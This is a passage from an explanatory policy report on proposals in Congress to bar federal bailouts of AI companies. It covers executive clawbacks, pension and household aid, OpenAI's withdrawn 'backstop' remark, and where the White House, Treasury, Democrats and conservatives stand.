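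The car loans also show that a refusal by Congress does not always prevent a rescue. On December 11, 2008, a bill to lend to the carmakers failed in the Senate. Eight days later, President George W. Bush announced loans to GM and Chrysler with money Congress had approved for the financial system.

### Recovering executives' gains

Existing law recovers some executives' gains, mostly where there was fraud, an accounting error or an improper payment:

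- A bankrupt company can reclaim payments it made within the previous two years, and often four under state law, if it meant to cheat its creditors or was insolvent and got too little in return. It can also reclaim some debts that it repaid to insiders in its last year.
- During a bankruptcy, a severance payment to a senior executive may not exceed ten times the average for ordinary staff that year.
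- Companies listed on a US stock exchange must recover up to three years of bonuses that they based on accounts they later had to correct, even if the executive did nothing wrong.
- Courts can order convicted executives to forfeit the proceeds of their crimes.

Executives of failed companies have fared very differently. Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, was convicted of fraud and sentenced to 25 years in prison. He gave up nearly all his wealth, including his Mississippi mansion, in a settlement with investors. Gary Winnick, Global Crossing's founder, sold more than $700 million of shares before the company collapsed. He never faced charges and paid $55 million toward a settlement with shareholders.

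The House text would go further by reaching executives who took "excessive risks". A similar rule exists for finance. After an orderly liquidation, the FDIC can recover two years' pay from senior executives who were substantially responsible for the failure. Congress could extend this rule to large AI companies, but it would have to define excessive risk. A rule that covered only future pay would be easiest to defend in court.

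In bankruptcy, money recovered from executives generally goes to creditors rather than to laid-off workers. If the hypothetical developer recovered $1 billion, its unsecured creditors, some of which might be hedge funds, would get 22.5 cents on the dollar instead of 20.

### Pension funds are investors too

A pension fund and a hedge fund that own the same bond rank equally in bankruptcy. If pension funds held $5 billion of the hypothetical developer's bonds, they would get $1 billion back. Paying them first would cover their claims in full but leave $3 billion for the other $35 billion of unsecured claims, or less than 9 cents on the dollar. Congress would have to amend the Bankruptcy Code to allow this, and lenders without the same protection would charge companies more.

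Even this change would not help most retirement savers, whose AI investments are mainly shares, or people whose savings are with a life insurer. Employees of a failed company have separate protection because the law keeps their retirement accounts apart from the employer's assets and a federal agency insures traditional pensions up to a limit.

Retirement plans differ in who bears investment losses. Savers bear the losses in their 401(k) accounts, but a government that runs a traditional public pension still has to pay the promised benefits, so taxpayers and future workers bear most of the loss. Federal money for such a fund might therefore help a state's budget more than its retirees.

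An investor rescue bases payments on losses, while household aid bases them on need. If AI shares fell by half, one retiree might lose $1 million and still have $1 million, while another might lose $10,000 and have $10,000 left. A government bailout that covered 20 percent of losses would give the first retiree $200,000 and the second $2,000. A program for retirees with low incomes and few savings, which would not be a bailout, might give the second several thousand dollars and the first nothing.

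Congress has rescued pensions before. A 2021 law provided money for failing plans that cover workers at many companies, including almost $36 billion for one Teamsters plan. The money saved several hundred thousand workers and retirees from large benefit cuts, and it also covered losses that came partly from the plan's investments. In the Congressional Progressive Caucus announcement of the House resolution, the economist Dean Baker, a supporter, used the word bailout himself when he praised the sponsors for making sure that "any bailout" would benefit the whole country.

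### Aid to workers, households and states

*Automatic stabilizers* already support households in a recession. People pay less income tax as their earnings fall, and more of them qualify for unemployment benefits, food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. No one has to prove that AI caused a layoff for this support to increase. Rent assistance does not grow automatically with need, because Congress gives it a fixed budget, which covers only about one in four eligible households.

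**Unemployment insurance** is mostly up to the states, which set the weekly payments. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. By 2025, California's maximum had been $450 a week for two decades, too little to help much with rent in San Francisco. Congress added $600 a week in 2020. It chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a share of each worker's former wage. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Preparing before a crash would give states time to fix those systems.

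**Help to state and local governments** can prevent spending cuts and tax increases when tax revenue falls. Nearly every state must balance its budget, so without help it has to take one of these steps or use its reserves. California is especially exposed to an AI crash because it relies heavily on income tax from high earners, including tax on their profits from selling shares. In 2021 Congress gave state, local and tribal governments $350 billion. It could instead make the federal share of Medicaid costs rise automatically with unemployment, which would free state money for teachers and other staff.

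Congress could also send cash to households automatically. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed starting payments when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The initial payments would equal about 0.7 percent of GDP, now more than $200 billion. Rescuing most single AI companies would take far less, so the House approach is not necessarily cheaper for taxpayers, and the argument for it depends on who gets the money.

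Most of these changes need an act of Congress, which President Trump could veto until his term ends in January 2029. Special budget rules sometimes let tax and spending measures pass the Senate with a simple majority, but changes to bankruptcy law usually need 60 votes to advance.

If Congress passed household aid programs, it would be easier to refuse a rescue later, because benefits that keep laid-off workers spending reduce the damage from refusing. Limits on borrowing would also make refusal easier. Household aid would not stop a run on a bond fund or restore credit to a financially sound manufacturer, so officials would still be under pressure to lend in a panic.

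## Where companies, the White House and the parties stand

Hardly anyone in Washington or the AI industry has argued publicly for bailing out AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, a White House adviser, progressive Democrats and at least one conservative columnist have all rejected the idea. They disagree more about other government help, such as guarantees and tax credits. The officials who could start a rescue without Congress have said the least.

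### OpenAI's "backstop" remark

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) includes a transcript in which she describes "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered, "Exactly." She also said nothing of the kind was in the works with the White House.

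Friar said a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same amount of its own money. For example, if lenders finance 60 percent of a chip purchase, a company with $4 billion of its own can borrow $6 billion and buy $10 billion of chips. If a guarantee persuades lenders to finance 90 percent, the same company can borrow $36 billion and buy $40 billion of chips.

The second advantage is also the main danger to taxpayers. If the chips lose 30 percent of their value and the company defaults, $10 billion of chips would still be worth $7 billion, enough to repay the $6 billion loan. But $40 billion of chips would be worth $28 billion, and the government would have to cover the $8 billion shortfall.

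Friar withdrew the remark the same day. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, in a post Tangermann quotes in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on November 6, writing that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. CIOL (2025), an Indian technology site, quotes him as saying of OpenAI, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He wrote that other companies would carry on serving customers.

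Altman expected OpenAI to end 2025 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year, and put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue. This comparison overstates the gap, because revenue was growing fast and most of the spending was due later. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year. Still, OpenAI could meet the later commitments only if it grew enormously or kept finding investors and lenders, which is why so many people took Friar's remark seriously.

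Altman has rejected a rescue more clearly than any other head of an AI company, but his statement is a weak guide to what would happen in a crisis. He spoke only for OpenAI. A later chief executive could ask for help, as could OpenAI's landlords, suppliers and lenders, who never promised to accept their losses.

### What OpenAI had asked for

Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), sent a letter of requests to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. The letter mainly concerned electricity, including a proposed national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. OpenAI also asked for several kinds of financial support, none of which was a rescue of a failing company.

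| Form of help | Who would receive it | OpenAI's position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for loans to buy AI chips | Buyers of chips, including OpenAI | Friar suggested it on November 5 and withdrew it the same day |
| Wider tax credit for chip manufacturing | Makers of AI servers and grid equipment, chip suppliers, AI data centers | Requested on October 27 |
| Grants, loans and loan guarantees | Manufacturers of grid parts, processed metals and similar supplies | Requested on October 27 |
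| Loan guarantees for US chip plants | Chip manufacturers | Altman acknowledged discussions about them |
| Computing that the government buys or owns | The government, which would decide how to use it | Altman suggested it on November 6 |
| Bailout of a company that fails in the market | The company and its investors | Altman rejected it |

The tax credit would have helped OpenAI's projects most directly. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), it is worth 35 percent of the investment, so it would cover $3.5 billion of a $10 billion data center. A chip manufacturer that owes no tax can already take the credit in cash. If Congress extended it to data centers on the same terms, a developer that had never made a profit could collect it too, though this would be a subsidy rather than a bailout.

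In her letter to the White House, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on November 18, Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI had asked for guarantees or grants that could prop up its "risky investments in commercial data centers". That overstates OpenAI's October request, in which Lehane proposed guarantees for manufacturers and mentioned data centers only in connection with the tax credit. But Warren also quoted a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles the US government can direct". Her office says this request covered companies building AI infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim eight months later that OpenAI wanted no guarantees for its data centers. Although a federal loan is not a guarantee, either would leave taxpayers with a loss if the borrower defaulted.

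### The White House, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to Friar on November 6, 2025. "There will be no federal bailout for AI," he wrote on X. He reasoned that the country had at least five big developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models), so if one failed, "others will take its place" (Newsio, 2025). In a follow-up post, Sacks said the administration did want to make it easier to get permits and generate power.

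Sacks's reasoning works well for one badly run developer, whose customers could switch to a competitor. It is less convincing if demand for AI falls and several developers run out of money at the same time, because the survivors might be too weak to take over the failed companies' leases and orders. Sacks also had no authority over the main rescue tools, which the Treasury and the Federal Reserve control.

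A day later, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a financial backstop for AI companies was "not on the table" and that the administration had no plans to consider one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Warren gave Sacks and Kratsios until December 1, 2025, to say whether officials had prepared any plan for an "explicit or implicit backstop", whom they had met, and how taxpayers would share in the benefits. By late January the White House had not answered, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

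In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". The dispute was about who is responsible if AI causes a catastrophe (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Bessent's refusal means that a developer might have to pay for harm its models cause, but it doesn't settle what the Treasury would do if the developer ran out of money.

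On October 21, Bessent told an audience of investors in New York, "I don't see a systemic problem." Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that he rejected comparisons with the dot-com bubble because the leading AI companies are profitable and their founders have a lot of their own money at stake. If he is right, the government will never need to consider a rescue, but he did not promise in these remarks to refuse one.

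The forecast also came at an awkward time, as technology shares were already falling. They fell further the next day, when Meta's stock plunged after its free cash flow turned negative, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. Negative free cash flow means a company's operations bring in less cash than it spends on buildings and equipment. A profitable company can sustain this for years, but only if it has savings or willing lenders.

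Hedgeweek also reports criticism of the setting. Journalists could not attend, and tickets cost at least $7,500. Janet Yellen, Bessent's predecessor, said she had always made sure that reporters could hear her speeches, so that nobody seemed to get privileged information. The Treasury replied that Bessent had made the same points in public before and that the event had raised more than $1 million to fight poverty. The criticism seems fair, because the Treasury secretary's views are among the most valuable information for lenders trying to guess whether the government would rescue AI companies.

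President Trump is reportedly interested in having the government take stakes in AI companies. That complicates the administration's position, because part-ownership would give the government a motive to rescue those companies, which Sacks did not address in his statement.

The Federal Reserve has described the danger in more detail than the Treasury but has been more cautious about remedies. It has maintained since 2015 that the law no longer allows it to lend to rescue a single failing company. It has little reason to say more about a broad program, because lenders would take more risk now if it promised to buy AI companies' bonds during a panic, and they might withdraw sooner if it ruled this out.

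Neither the White House nor the Treasury appears to have responded to Schiff or H.Res. 1642 by name. They may see no need to, since Republican leaders can ignore the measure until January.

### Democrats and their allies

Support among elected Democrats is strongest on the party's left. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has nearly 100 members, but only 13 House Democrats sponsored the resolution when he introduced it. In the caucus's announcement, he said that technology billionaires "expect taxpayers to bail them out", and Waters said they should not. Casar gave no evidence for this, and OpenAI has denied it. Waters's warning doesn't depend on Casar's claim, since Congress can oppose a bailout whether or not companies expect one.

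Warren has examined OpenAI's finances more closely than the sponsors of either resolution have. On January 29, 2026, she asked Altman under what circumstances OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout and requested an answer by February 13. In her letters, she put the company's losses in the first half of 2025 at $13.5 billion, more than three times its revenue. She suspects that OpenAI may be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to save it.

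There is little evidence of a deliberate strategy. OpenAI needs more computing than any one supplier can easily provide, so it would have signed large contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and CoreWeave even if it had never thought about a bailout. The contracts could have the same effect on officials whether or not OpenAI intended it.

Warren calls tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, but objects when taxpayers bear the risk while executives and investors keep the profits. Her position leaves room for a guarantee that charges a fair fee or gives the public a share of the gains. Some campaigners want a stricter line. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence in government, urged Democrats to reject public funds for an AI bailout "under any circumstance" in its November 20 statement, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility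 of AI Bailout* (2026).

Schiff's involvement suggests that the idea is spreading beyond the left, since he belonged to the centrist New Democrat Coalition while in the House. Support from Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is less certain. Manríquez sees a similarity between H.Res. 1642 and Jeffries's promise after the election to bring accountability for corruption. But Jeffries mentioned neither AI nor bailouts in the words quoted, so they are poor evidence that he would bring the resolution to a vote.

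Thirteen organizations endorsed the House resolution, for what are probably quite different reasons:

- **Financial reform and consumer groups** include Americans for Financial Reform, the Center for Responsible Lending and the American Economic Liberties Project. They want to avoid another 2008. Morgan Harper of the American Economic Liberties Project said Americans were already paying for the AI boom through higher power bills and "should not pay a second time with a bailout."
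- **Labor and retirement groups** include the American Federation of Teachers, Jobs With Justice and Social Security Works. Many teachers have public pensions that own shares in large technology companies, so an AI crash could hurt them as savers as well as taxpayers.
- The **Future of Life Institute** works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Cheap loans speed up the construction of data centers, so a group that wants slower development has its own reason to oppose anything that makes them cheaper.
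- **Shareholder groups and political campaigners** make up the rest. They are the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, Indivisible, Demand Progress Action, Guardrails Action and P Street.

These groups and their allies disagree with some Democrats about what to oppose. On November 25, two days after Semafor reported Schiff's plan, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, attacked a bipartisan construction-permitting bill as a package of giveaways to the AI sector. Easier permits can save builders a lot of money, but they go to healthy companies as well as failing ones, and they do not repay lenders. A senator could support both the bill and Schiff's resolution without seeing a contradiction, but critics who call the bill a bailout could accuse that senator of hypocrisy.

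### The conservative case for the same policy

No Republican was an original sponsor of H.Res. 1642, but its opposition to bailouts is consistent with free-market conservatism. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, published the day after the resolution was introduced, Townhall writer Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to embrace it. Townhall is a conservative news site.

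The free-market argument against bailouts is that losses are useful. An investor who loses money on an empty data center will be more careful next time, and the building, staff and electricity become available to someone with a better use for them. A bailout keeps those resources where they are. It also favors companies large or well connected enough to get one over competitors that borrowed less. Many Republicans acted on this view in September 2008, when more than two-thirds of those in the House voted against the financial rescue that a Republican president wanted.

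Some conservatives apply the same argument to government ownership. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that federal stakes in AI companies would concentrate even more power in Washington. The article appeared in *The New American*, a magazine linked to the right-wing John Birch Society. Kyrylenko thus disagrees with Trump and with Democrats who would let the public share in AI profits by holding shares.

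But Republicans would have trouble with the rest of the House text. It supports federal spending on jobs, housing and state payrolls, and it would make executives who took "excessive risks" return their gains, even if they broke no law. The sentence reported from Schiff's resolution contains neither demand. Republican senators who agreed with Bolt could vote for it more easily, though the words about "wealthy investors" and "working families" might put some of them off. Townhall's own report, *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (Charles, 2026), presented the plan mainly as a warning to the industry.

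Schiff would need between four and nine Republican votes to overcome a determined objection in the Senate. A columnist's approval is only weak evidence that he could get them, because senators also have to consider their party leaders, their donors and a president who might want to keep his options open.

### Whether the message would work with voters

According to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, Democrats expect an attack on AI companies' "precarious financing" to resonate with voters.

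Even Altman conceded to *Time* that "people are pretty negative on AI" and "hate data centers—right now, at least", in an interview that Fortune reported in August 2026. But he was talking about AI and data centers in general, and someone who dislikes both might still support a rescue that protected a pension or a local bank. The midterms were not a test of the anti-bailout message either, because Casar and Waters introduced their resolution five days before the election, after many people had already voted, and Schiff published his op-ed about two weeks afterward.

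The wording of a poll on bailouts can decide its result. Two national polls asked American adults about the financial rescue between September 19 and 22, 2008. The Pew Research Center described the government as potentially investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57 percent called this the right thing to do, while 30 percent called it wrong. The *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg asked whether the government should use taxpayers' dollars to rescue ailing financial firms, or whether bailing out private companies was not its responsibility. In that poll, 31 percent favored a rescue and 55 percent said it was not the government's responsibility.

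Schiff's phrase "bail out corporations and wealthy investors" is close to the wording of the second question, so it would probably poll well before a crash. After one, supporters of a rescue would talk about jobs, savings and a secure financial system, as in the first question. The 2008 polls suggest that many of the same voters could agree with both arguments. Democrats may therefore gain from Schiff's message in an ordinary election season, but it may give them little protection against demands for help in a panic.

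### A House vote and the prospect of a binding law

Manríquez reported on November 5, 2026, that Casar wanted a floor vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won the House. Democrats won the House, so Casar can ask for a vote once he reintroduces the measure. At least three of the 13 original sponsors, Jan Schakowsky, Danny Davis and Jesús García, did not run for re-election, so he would need at least 208 more supporters to reach 218, a majority of the full House.

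Most of those votes would have to come from Democrats who have not yet taken a position. Some may object to the clause that could be read as opposing emergency loans to healthy banks, and others may object to the open-ended promises of aid. Casar could win them over by narrowing the text, but groups that endorsed the original might complain that he had weakened it.

Manríquez also writes that the Democratic victory makes binding limits on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and the Exchange Stabilization Fund "a live question for the first time". That may be true for AI companies, but Congress has limited these powers before. It restricted the fund in 2008, emergency lending in 2010, and the pandemic bond programs in 2020, each time after a rescue. Restricting them before an AI crash would be more unusual, and supporters could not cite a recent abuse to justify it.

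As of early December, Casar, Waters and Schiff do not appear to have introduced a bill to ban a federal backstop for AI companies. Such a bill would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. The administration's own statements could help the bill's supporters, because if officials have ruled out a backstop, they have less reason to resist a ban on one. The Treasury would probably answer that it opposes a bailout but must keep its emergency powers for unforeseen crises.

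Waters could press for a clearer answer without a new law. If she becomes chair of the Financial Services Committee in January, she can hold hearings and ask Bessent under oath whether he would approve an emergency program to buy AI companies' bonds. Warren could ask the same question in the Senate if she leads the Banking Committee. By then, more than a year will have passed since the White House missed her first deadline.
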